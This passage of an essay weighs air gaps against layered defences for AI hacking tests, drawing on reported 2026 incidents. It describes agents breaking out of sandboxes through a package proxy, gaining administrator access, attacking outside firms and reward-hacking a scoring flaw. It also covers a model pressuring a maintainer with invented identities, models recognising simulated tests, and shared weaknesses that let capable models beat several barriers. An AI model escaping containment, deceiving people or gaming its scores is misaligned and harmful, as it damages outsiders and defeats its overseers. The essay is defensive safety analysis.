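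An air gap still leaves a possible route out, because staff must bring out at least the scores and usually the transcripts. They may also bring out attack programs that the model wrote, so that engineers can study them. A working attack program can do much more harm to the computer that receives it than a list of scores can. A model could also write its transcripts to influence the staff who read them. None of the public incidents involved this, but in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Mythos 5 used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer.

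None of the 2026 incidents involved a test behind a true air gap, so there is no direct evidence of how well one contains a capable model. The case for an air gap rests mostly on its design. It removes live connections, and in every known incident where a model harmed outsiders during a test, the model used a live connection. An air gap with strict control over what leaves the test environment is close to sufficient for protecting outsiders while a test is running.

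According to Pellerin (2010), in *Lynn*, the Pentagon stopped relying on separation alone after its 2008 infection. It adopted a layered defence that included searching its own networks for intruders who had got through. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas similarly said in 2021 that an air gap offers extra protection but is "not a silver bullet" against outdated systems and poor staff habits.

### Why fixes arrive late

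Systems behind an air gap easily become outdated because they cannot download updates. Someone has to learn that a fix exists, obtain it, check it and carry it in. In December 2021, keeping an air-gapped network up to date with Log4j fixes would have required four such deliveries in under three weeks. If the staff had missed one, the network would have kept a known flaw.

NIST's guide gives other reasons industrial systems get fixes late. Operators should test a patch on a separate system first, since a bad one could stop production or endanger people. Some plants run almost continuously, with only short maintenance periods, and some old equipment runs on operating systems that no longer receive fixes. Few of these reasons apply to an AI test, because a laboratory can shut down its enclave between tests. How late fixes reach the enclave depends mainly on how often someone refreshes the snapshot.

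Old flaws could make the model's work easier. OpenAI's agents had to discover the flaws in the package proxy themselves, but JFrog has since published dozens of advisories. A newer model may have read about those flaws during training. If the enclave still runs the old version of the proxy, the model only needs to recognise it. *ExploitGym* tests roughly this ability.

Some delay is useful, however, because a week-old snapshot is less likely to contain a new worm than one made this morning. A laboratory can wait several days before accepting most new packages and make an exception for urgent fixes, but someone has to decide which fixes are urgent.

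### If the model can reach nothing else

A defender of air gaps can answer that late patching hardly matters, because an unpatched flaw is much less dangerous if an attacker who exploits it can reach nothing outside the enclave. This is a good answer for the Log4Shell attacks of 2021, because the vulnerable machine could not have contacted the attacker's server, even if the attacker's text had arrived on removable media.

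An air gap offers less protection against Log4j when the attacker is a model inside the enclave, because a vulnerable server there could fetch code from the model's own machine. The air gap would limit the damage to the enclave, so the potential harm depends on how much the enclave contains.

At OpenAI, the agents did considerable damage without leaving the company's network. They overloaded the package proxy, and by July 19 they had gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines, according to OpenAI's August account. If OpenAI had air-gapped its entire research network as one unit, Hugging Face would have been safe, but the agents could still have attacked that cluster. NIST makes the same point about firewalls, which do not stop an attacker from moving around within the zone they surround. Stuxnet is a more extreme example, since the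 equipment it damaged was inside the separated network.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by running only one test in a small enclave, with no other research and no credentials that work elsewhere, and erasing the machines afterwards. If the model then wrecks the enclave, the laboratory loses some time and perhaps some hardware. The reply about unpatched flaws is convincing for an enclave like this, at least for physical and financial damage.

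The case for an air gap is much weaker when it comes to protecting the test's results. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent that had to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. None of the steps OpenAI described required an internet connection, so an air gap would probably not have prevented this. Because the agents communicated without approval, a high score might also have reflected the group's work rather than one agent's ability.

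These results matter outside the enclave because developers use them to choose a model's safeguards before release. An inflated hacking score might lead to unnecessary restrictions. If a model lowered its score, the developer might release it with too few safeguards, and the harm would come later through ordinary customers' use. OpenAI describes agents that cheated to score higher, but an agent that controls the scoring system could change a score in either direction.

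For this reason, patching software inside the enclave still matters, especially the programs that record and score the test. The laboratory can also keep the scoring on a separate machine that the model cannot control, stop runs from communicating with each other, and have people or other software check how the model reached its answers, as the published version of *ExploitGym* does.

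## What testing without outside connections costs

An air gap requires staff time and hardware, and the laboratory loses some of the information it wanted from the test. No laboratory appears to have published the price of air-gapping a round of hacking tests. Most available figures come from related work, such as cleaning up after an escape or building sites that can keep out foreign spies.

### Missing files and lower scores

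Before an air-gapped test, staff have to decide which packages and files to carry in. They can't foresee everything, because the model chooses its own approach and may need a tool nobody expected. If the tool is missing, the model has to write a substitute, try another method or give up. Its score then falls for a reason that has little to do with its hacking skill.

Missing files made OpenAI's spreadsheet task of May 8 impossible, but an outside connection does not always solve that problem. According to OpenAI, an agent in another training run could not get a protein database file on May 12. It left a note on the package proxy asking other agents to upload the file, and that note was the first entry on what became the agents' message board. That experiment had internet access through a web cache, but a second agent searched public sources the next day and did not find the file either.

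Impossible tasks also encourage agents to look for a way out, as happened at OpenAI, so Anthropic asks its partners to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable. In an air-gapped test, staff could confirm this by running a known solution inside the enclave with the same snapshot. That would reveal any missing packages that the known solution needs, but not others that a model would need for a different solution.

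*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound, because it proves that the model can do at least that much. A failure proves much less. Missing packages lower the bound, and a developer may mistake a low score for the limit of what the model can do. Staff can reduce this error by reading the failed attempts, adding whatever the model tried to use but lacked, and running those tasks again, but this requires another delivery and another round of testing.

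### A setting the model may recognise

Some tasks depend on the live internet, and no snapshot can replace it. A test of whether a model can find exposed passwords online, for example, needs the websites where people expose them. AISI left internet access on in its July test partly because of resources like these.

The nearest offline substitute for the internet is a simulation like the one AISI's researchers used for their replays, but some models noticed that it was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 24% of runs of the simulated hacking challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol stated in its reasoning that its results were fabricated. GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left that model out of their replays of the real incident. Mythos 5 was easier to fool. In one run it examined the security certificate of a fake copy of GitHub, the code-sharing site, and concluded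 that it had reached the real site.

Such suspicions can distort a test in either direction. A model may attack more freely than it would outside if it believes nothing around it is real, or behave better than usual if it believes someone is checking its conduct.

There is some evidence for each effect. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. This is only a correlation, since the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. As evidence for the opposite effect, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero in more realistic settings. Those researchers also gave the models fewer nudges to misbehave,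 so realism may not explain the whole drop.

An air gap causes only part of this problem. An enclave can contain real computers running real programs, so testers need to simulate only what lies outside it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some high-stakes tasks may look like tests in any setting, because developers probably do not yet give models such tasks in ordinary work. Testers can also bring in recordings of ordinary use. *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes a method that replays the start of real conversations. With this method, models suspected a test about as often as they did in actual use.

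Isolation does more damage to tests of how a model behaves than to tests of what it can do. A model that recognises *ExploitGym* as a test can still show its hacking skill if it tries, but a test of whether it would attack a stranger depends much more on what the model believes about its surroundings.

### Slower research

OpenAI disclosed the escape on July 21 and said it was introducing strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it waited for patches. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail four weeks later. The company had stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed these workloads one by one before restarting them. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models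 intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the escape alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. At Anthropic, a security effort that began in April, before the July incidents, took about 150 product engineers off their normal work. The company later paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

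These figures are not the price of an air gap, because they include an investigation, new monitoring and repairs to systems the companies had built for faster work. A laboratory that planned an enclave from the start would avoid much of that disruption, but it would still pay for deliveries and repeated runs at every test.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, while many workloads were still paused, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that the restrictions slowed the company less than its statements imply. But the number doesn't reflect the size of the experiments, and OpenAI had put its largest run on hold in favour of smaller ones. Its researchers were also handing more work to agents, which could have raised the number despite the restrictions.

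People who work on classified systems have faced this trade-off for longer. OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* summarises a panel on using AI for such work, which took the view that complete air-gapping "preserves security but stalls the mission." The panel was discussing the analysis of secret data, whereas a hacking test needs less from outside, so air-gapping should delay it less.

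### Chips and buildings

The enclave needs the model's weights and enough AI chips to run the model. A laboratory can use spare chips from its main network for an air-gapped test only if it disconnects them first.

The most detailed plans for sealed AI facilities come from efforts to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, sets out five security levels for AI developers. The strictest, Level 5, is designed to defend against the most capable state attackers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose reaching it with an air-gapped network in purpose-built facilities. They say the necessary capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice" and hope to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The think tank IFP published a proposal for government-backed Level 5 data centres that would need "tens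 of billions" of dollars.

Those plans go well beyond what a hacking test needs. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion, and their draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions. Level 5 also has to accommodate training, which uses far more hardware than running a finished model. IFP recommends starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch, which is closer to what a test requires, but it gives no price for a pilot.

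Precision Federal, a government contractor, estimates that a secure room with two or three workstations costs $250,000 to $750,000 to build and $50,000 to $150,000 a year to run. These rough figures come from a company blog and don't include AI chips for a large model.

The number of chips determines how long a test takes. An enclave with 500 chips would need 250 days to match the 3 million GPU hours that JFrog estimated for the events at OpenAI. Most tests are much smaller, but a laboratory could not use a small enclave to find out quickly what thousands of persistent agents can do together.

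Leaving chips idle between tests also costs money. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a cost model to estimate that opening a 100-megawatt data centre one year late loses more than $500 million. At the same ratio, a one-megawatt enclave, enough for several hundred chips, would lose about $5 million in an idle year. The comparison is loose, because a late opening is not the same as an idle machine, but it suggests that unused chips could cost more than the room around them, and that a laboratory should find other sealed work for the enclave between tests.

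### Access for outside evaluators

An air gap prevents outside evaluators from reaching the model over the internet, so they must either visit the developer's enclave or build their own and receive a copy of the weights.

Visits limit how many people can take part and for how long. Evaluators already tend to have little time and limited access to the model, and better access would help them avoid missing or exaggerating dangerous abilities. Developers also have reasons to restrict visitors. RAND's Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some valuable technical methods. Under the Level 5 draft, anyone entering the most protected areas without an escort would need the highest of five internal clearances.

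Evaluators who work on site also depend more on their host. The METR and Redwood researchers, for example, had to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of their review. An air gap does not require restrictions like this, but it gives the developer control of the building where evaluators work as well as the model.

Sending the weights out leaves evaluators more independent, but it creates a second copy that someone could steal. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers might obtain a model. A small non-profit would also have to pay for its own chips and guards. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, weighs evaluators' need for access against the security risks. A shared enclave run by a government body could spread the cost, but every evaluator would then rely on one operator, as four laboratories relied on Irregular.

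### The danger of testing less

If air-gapped tests are slower and more expensive, a laboratory may run fewer of them and miss weak safeguards. This could make the public less safe, because a test puts outsiders at risk for days or weeks, while a model released with weak safeguards may be available to millions of people for months.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking risk in its safety rules. It then extended its new monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing. Without early evidence of this risk, the company would have had much less reason to extend the monitoring before release.

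However, a laboratory can respond to slower tests by delaying the release instead of testing less. The laboratory then loses time and money, but isolation does not hide a dangerous ability. The main question is whether laboratories would wait. IFP argues that competition discourages any one company from investing heavily in security when its rivals do not, and the same pressure would discourage companies from delaying a release.

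A supporter of air gaps can also reply that escapes reduce testing because they destroy the trust that testers need. The summer of 2026 provides some evidence. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the UK institute changed its procedures. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that they cited the incident as an example of the danger.

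The reply is sound, but the damage to trust so far has been limited. Anthropic had resumed both kinds of test by the end of August. An escape that injured people or shut down a hospital could halt testing for much longer, and the halt would probably also affect laboratories that had tested carefully.

### An illustrative break-even sum

Suppose that isolation adds $2 million to a round of tests and that an escape would cost $500 million. Both numbers are inventions for the sake of the example. Isolation pays for itself if the harm it prevents, on average, is worth more than its cost:

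reduction in the chance of escape × harm from an escape > cost of isolation

If isolation costs $2 million per round of testing and an escape would cause $500 million in harm, isolation is worth the money when it cuts the chance of an escape by more than 0.4 percentage points, or one escape in 250 rounds. Doubling the harm would halve this threshold.

| Harm from one escape | Reduction needed to justify $2 million | Equivalent to one escape fewer in |
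|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 percentage points | 5 rounds |
| $50 million | 4 points | 25 rounds |
| $500 million | 0.4 points | 250 rounds |
| $5 billion | 0.04 points | 2,500 rounds |
| $50 billion | 0.004 points | 25,000 rounds |

Isolation can cut the chance of an escape by 0.4 points only if that chance would otherwise be at least 0.4%. A short test of a weak model might fall below that level even with a package proxy. A round of 20,000 independent runs reaches it if each run has a 1 in 5 million chance of causing an escape. The case for isolation is therefore much stronger for large tests of capable models than for small ones. The laboratory should also measure the reduction against the cheaper safeguards it would otherwise use, since these may already have removed most of the risk.

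The $500 million is best understood as an average. The publicly known damage at Hugging Face looks much smaller, but a rare disaster can raise the average a lot. If 99 escapes in 100 cost $10 million each and the remaining one costs $50 billion, the average is about $510 million, almost all of it from the single disaster. People who agree on everything that happened in 2026 can therefore still reach different conclusions about air gaps, because they have different estimates of how likely that disaster is.

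The basic calculation also leaves out the information that testers may lose through isolation. Suppose an air-gapped test is 0.1 percentage points more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and each miss leads to $10 billion of harm after release. This adds $10 million to the average cost of isolation, compared with $2 million for hardware and staff. The total is then $12 million, and the break-even reduction in the chance of an escape rises from 0.4 to 2.4 points. If the extra chance of a miss were 5 points, the added cost would be $500 million, and isolation would not be worth the money even if it prevented an otherwise certain escape.

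### When the victims are outsiders

The calculation so far counts harm to everyone equally. A laboratory deciding for itself may count only its own losses. If it would bear $50 million of the $500 million, its break-even point rises from 0.4 to 4 percentage points.

Suppose isolation would cost $2 million and cut the chance of escape by 2 percentage points, preventing an average of $10 million of harm. Society as a whole would benefit, but the laboratory itself would save only $1 million, so a purely self-interested laboratory would refuse to pay for it.

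IFP makes this argument about the theft and sabotage of AI systems, saying that companies bear "only a fraction" of the potential harm. The argument applies at least as well to escapes. After the July attack, Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines the agents had compromised and replace its login credentials. OpenAI also reported that an agent had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later attacks. That customer had no part in deciding to connect the test to a package proxy.

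Outsiders benefit from hacking tests because the results can make released models safer. But that benefit is spread across everyone, while the damage from an escape falls on whichever company or programmer the model reaches. Scott told Alspach that preventing harm to the wider community is part of the responsibility of developing such models.

A narrow count of a laboratory's losses would miss lost customers, investigations and the prospect of stricter laws. A binding promise to compensate victims would bring the laboratory's break-even point closer to 0.4 points. The promise would work best for harm that someone can trace and price, such as Hugging Face's repairs. It would work less well in a case like the UK institute's. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have reached users who might never have learned where it came from.

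## Whether weaker isolation can be enough

Premise 4 is that nothing short of an air gap lowers the risk enough. This may mean either that nothing else could prevent an escape or that nothing else makes an escape unlikely enough for the test to be acceptable.

Measures weaker than an air gap have prevented some escapes, so the claim that nothing else could prevent one is false. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, and the agent got out only because the package proxy offered another route. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal tests and, where it had used its own sandbox tools, found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. These measures don't guarantee containment, but neither does an air gap, because staff still carry results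 out of it.

The claim about acceptable risk is harder to judge, because it depends on what rate of escapes people would accept. Suppose everyone affected would accept one escape in 1,000 rounds of testing. A filtered network that fails once in 5,000 rounds meets that standard, so an air gap would be safer but not necessary. One that fails once in 200 rounds would be too risky. No laboratory appears to have published the rate of escapes it would accept.

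Whether weaker isolation is enough can also vary from test to test, but premise 4 covers every risky test. If weaker isolation is enough for even one of them, the premise is false as worded. A version limited to the most dangerous tests could still be true.

### What OpenAI built after the proxy failed

The main alternative to an air gap is a set of independent barriers, so a model that gets through one still faces the others. OpenAI moved to this design after the July incident, but its emergency response was closer to a full disconnection. From July 20, OpenAI blocked *ExploitGym* from running and required every workload in the affected research environment to run inside a small virtual machine. At first it denied all these workloads outbound network access. It also cut them off from the package proxy, then removed the proxy from that environment. On July 25 it stopped all training and use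 of the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI replaced the total ban with a permanent design that bars high-risk work from direct and indirect internet access but lets it use a cached service, which supplies online material that certain tasks need. The model's code runs in a virtual-machine sandbox, which separates it from the underlying computer. One set of network controls applies at the sandbox and another across the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that the model can reach. It says it aims to leave "minimal, if any, paths outward" even if an agent takes over an entire cluster.

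Monitoring is another layer of protection. OpenAI is extending a system that checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, staff had let a test continue after an alarm.

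According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since OpenAI found that the agents described their attempts at deception very openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI assessed the monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch something unfamiliar.

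OpenAI chose layers over a permanent ban, which shows what the company considers workable. This is weak evidence that the layers are safe enough, because OpenAI also had a strong interest in restarting its research.

### One barrier at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI, by contrast, had several barriers, but they depended on one shared service. The tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic had no second barrier, so an open connection was enough to expose outsiders.

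Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. In a wider security effort that began in April, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

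Its new rules for outside partners include checking the isolation before each evaluation. The partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test starts. Staff must supervise this search closely, and it must run without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model finds a way out, it should stop and report it.

The rules also change how partners write prompts. They should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. In the Irregular tests, the models were told they had no access, which was false and gave them a reason to believe that real companies were part of a simulation. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open.

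Anthropic's search of its internal transcripts supports using several layers. Anthropic found various mistakes in how staff had configured sandboxes, and models had used these mistakes, though without compromising any outside system. If such mistakes are common, a laboratory should expect to need its second barrier sometimes.

### What governments have advised

The most relevant US guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents.

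The recommended practice on network access is to limit what agents can reach, with a strict list of approved destinations "where possible", and to route any access they need through a monitored gateway. This is weaker than an air gap. A package proxy is one kind of gateway, so this practice alone would permit something close to the arrangement that failed at OpenAI.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws and misconfigurations. A laboratory that followed this advice would have to plan for its gateway to fail. The agencies also recommend single-use machines, limits on communication between agents, and a check of the containment before work resumes after an incident.

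Discarding machines after each test addresses a problem that OpenAI had in July, when one test made the next escape easier. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access to the package proxy. Horatau points out that OpenAI's clean-up had left this material where anyone in the environment could read it.

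The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, also advised organizations to protect AI agents with several overlapping controls. Its July guidance included isolating agents and checking third-party dependencies before use (ASD, 2026). Checking dependencies is a sensible response to Log4j, but it would not reliably reveal a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

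In November the agency published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers higher-risk tests, including those where testers reduce or disable a model's safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It also advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to issue login credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

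Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied similar measures to its own work. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its July incident and was able to resume most of its testing by October 1. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

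All three governments have therefore recommended or adopted layers of protection. This is only modest evidence against premise 4, partly because the US document covers ordinary training as well as hacking tests, and a rule strict enough for the most dangerous test would be excessive for much of that work.

Formal standards may take time. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the Institute wants to help establish practices that could later inform technical standards, and that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". For now, the organization that runs a test largely decides how much risk is acceptable, although outsiders bear much of that risk.

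### When two barriers share a weakness

The case for layers rests on a simple calculation. Suppose a laboratory runs a test behind two barriers, and each fails once in 100 campaigns. A campaign here is a full round of testing, with all its runs. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in the same campaign only once in 10,000:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Now suppose that a common cause defeats both barriers once in 200 campaigns. The model can escape if the common cause occurs, or if it does not occur and both barriers fail separately:

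1/200 + (199/200 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0051, or about 1 in 196

With these invented numbers, the common cause makes an escape about 50 times as likely and accounts for 98% of the total risk. In general, once two barriers are fairly reliable, most of the remaining risk comes from the weaknesses they share.

This affects which improvements are worth making. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the system with two barriers and a common cause of failure. Any third barrier also fails once in 100 campaigns.

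| Change | Chance of an escape per campaign |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 196 |
| Make both barriers ten times as reliable | 1 in 200 |
| Add a third barrier that the common cause also defeats | 1 in 200 |
| Make the common cause ten times rarer | 1 in 1,667 |
| Eliminate the common cause | 1 in 10,000 |
| Add a third barrier that the common cause does not affect | 1 in 19,600 |

Improving or adding barriers achieves almost nothing while the common cause of failure remains. A laboratory could spend heavily on a stronger sandbox and a stricter firewall and still have nearly the same chance of an escape.

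OpenAI's package proxy was a common cause of this kind. Agents needed packages, so the sandbox and the network controls both had to let the test machine reach the proxy. A flaw in the proxy therefore got agents past both barriers, however well the rest of each worked. The security company Rapid7 draws the same lesson in *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), writing that "a chokepoint only works as a control if it can withstand pressure." It counts package mirrors and proxies as part of the security boundary whenever they stand between a capable agent and the internet.

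The cached service in OpenAI's new design needs the same scrutiny because it occupies a similar position. Both network layers must make an exception for it so that high-risk work can use it. If the service holds only stored copies and has no outbound connection, a model that took it over would still have no route to the internet. But it probably does have one, since some other research work can fetch live content through it.

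A laboratory could deal with this by running a separate copy of the service for high-risk tests, as an offline snapshot that cannot fetch anything new. This would be somewhat less convenient, since staff would have to refresh the copy, but it would remove the most obvious common cause.

Anthropic makes a similar exception by letting its partners connect the test environment to the model. The servers at the other end handle whatever the test environment sends them, so they are part of the boundary too. Anthropic asks partners to keep the access keys for this connection outside the test environment, which limits what a model inside could do with the connection.

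People can also cause two barriers to fail together. The same engineer may configure both and misunderstand them in the same way, or one administrator account may control both. In the Irregular case, two companies mistakenly believed that the environment had no connection. A second firewall would have helped only if someone had set it up without relying on that belief.

### A capable model as a common cause

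The barriers can also fail together because a model skilled enough to get through one is more likely to get through the next. Suppose nine in ten campaigns involve models with no chance against either barrier, and the tenth involves a model with a one in ten chance against each. Across all campaigns, each barrier still fails once in 100, but both fail together once in 1,000 campaigns, instead of the once in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

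All of those escapes involve the strongest model, and each campaign that tests it has a 1 in 100 chance of an escape. A laboratory that looked only at its overall record would underestimate the risk from that model, the one it should worry about most, by a factor of ten.

OpenAI now designs its defences on the assumption that a model may find unknown flaws, gain more privileges and attack the security controls themselves. This is a good reason not to be too confident in a risk estimate that multiplies together each barrier's small chance of failing. That calculation works well for barriers that fail by accident, but a model that is trying to get out will look for weaknesses the barriers share.

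The likelihood that the layers fail from a common cause can decide whether an air gap is worth its price. In the earlier illustrative figures, isolation adds $2 million to the cost of a campaign, and an escape costs $500 million on average. If the layers fail once in 196 campaigns, the average harm is about $2.5 million per campaign, so an air gap that prevented every escape would just pay for itself. If they fail once in 10,000 campaigns, the average harm is $50,000 per campaign, and the air gap would be worth buying only if an escape cost more than $20 billion on average.

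Two people could therefore agree about the drawbacks of isolation and the harm from an escape but disagree about premise 4, because one believes the laboratory's barriers are independent and the other suspects they share something nobody has noticed.

### What each approach does better

The best argument for an air gap is that it does not depend on flawless software. With no outside connection, a model cannot reach the internet through a flaw in a package server. Anyone who relies on layers of protection instead has to estimate how often each one fails and how often they fail together, and nobody has published measured rates for the barriers around AI tests.

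An air gap also keeps working as models improve. A filter that stopped last year's model may fail against this year's, but a model that is better at hacking still can't send data over a network connection that doesn't exist. A laboratory that uses layered defences has to reassess them for each new model and as its own systems change, whereas a small sealed enclave gives staff much less to recheck. OpenAI notes that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can accidentally create security gaps, so it plans to have its models test its defences regularly.

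Layers allow useful tests that an air gap would rule out, such as a test of how a model uses live websites. Layers inside a network also protect its other machines and the test's results, which an air gap around the whole network does not. If someone forgets a firewall rule, a second set of network controls may still block the connection, and monitoring may show that the model tried to use it. An air gap with no other controls behind it has the same weakness as Irregular's environment, because the isolation depends on one belief about the network being true.

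Monitoring is probably the least certain of the layers. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. Some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Monitoring that only alerts people can also be too slow. The malicious package from one of Irregular's tests was public for only about an hour, so someone alerted after 30 minutes might have prevented only part of the harm. Anthropic's classifier blocks the action, which is a better design for fast-moving harm if the classifier recognises the action.

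A laboratory can combine an air gap with other layers of defense by putting virtual-machine sandboxes and monitoring inside a sealed enclave, where they would limit damage and record what the model did. The practical choice is therefore whether to make a physical gap one of the layers. For tests that need no live access to anything outside, the main objections to adding one are cost and delay.

### Matching isolation to the test

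Choosing isolation according to risk is an established idea. In August 2025, the UK's AISI released a set of sandboxing tools with advice on how to choose between them, so that senior staff and technical leads could decide case by case, based on each test's risks. Its later Playbook for running evaluations describes isolation as "matching containment to the risk of the work".

The calls for air gaps in July were also narrower than premise 4. The experts in Alspach's article thought standard network restrictions might no longer be enough for the models with the most powerful hacking abilities. Few people appear to be asking for an air gap around every test of every model.

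The choice should depend on how capable the model is, which of its safeguards are off, and how much harm it could do if it got out. The number and length of the runs matter too, since more runs and longer ones give the model more chances to find a flaw. The table gives one reasonable way to apply these considerations, but nobody has measured exactly where the boundaries between its rows should lie.

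| Test | Isolation that is probably enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few short runs of a model that is poor at finding unknown flaws | A package proxy with few approved destinations, a verified block on all other traffic, and live monitoring | The model is unlikely to get through the proxy, but even a weak model can misuse an open connection |
| A released model with its hacking safeguards off | An offline snapshot, with two independent controls blocking outbound traffic | No server that the model can reach should be able to contact the outside |
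| Ordinary training of a highly capable model that uses tools | The same as for a released model with its safeguards off | Agents at OpenAI first looked for a way out during a spreadsheet task |
| Thousands of long runs of a new and possibly more capable model, with its safeguards off | An air gap, or a device that lets data in but not out | The model's ability is unknown and it has many chances to find a flaw |
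| A test that needs the live internet | A short list of approved destinations, with staff watching and able to stop every run | An air gap would make the test impossible |

The option in the last row is the least satisfactory. Approved destinations can be misused, and the people who run those sites have not agreed to take part. If a new model has unknown abilities and its safeguards are off, it may be better to postpone the live test until a sealed test has shown what the model can do.

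Premise 4 is therefore too broad as worded. An offline snapshot behind independent controls should be enough for many risky tests, if someone has checked that the controls work and share no obvious weakness. The premise is much more convincing for large tests of the most capable models with their safeguards off. Those tests could do the most harm, and for them the laboratory has the least reason to trust its estimate of how often its barriers fail.

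The right level of isolation for a hacking test depends on how capable the model is, but the laboratory has to choose it before the test has measured that. Experience with the previous model can be badly out of date. For example, Claude Mythos Preview solved about ten times as many *ExploitGym* tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, the UK institute already had a system for matching isolation to risk, but it was still relying on a judgment it had made about earlier models.

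It is safer to begin with strict isolation and relax it if the results allow. A laboratory could run a small first round in an air-gapped enclave, with enough attempts to estimate the model's skill reasonably well. If the model did poorly, staff would have to check that it had not failed merely because it lacked a tool. Later rounds could then use an offline snapshot on a connected network, or a closely monitored proxy.
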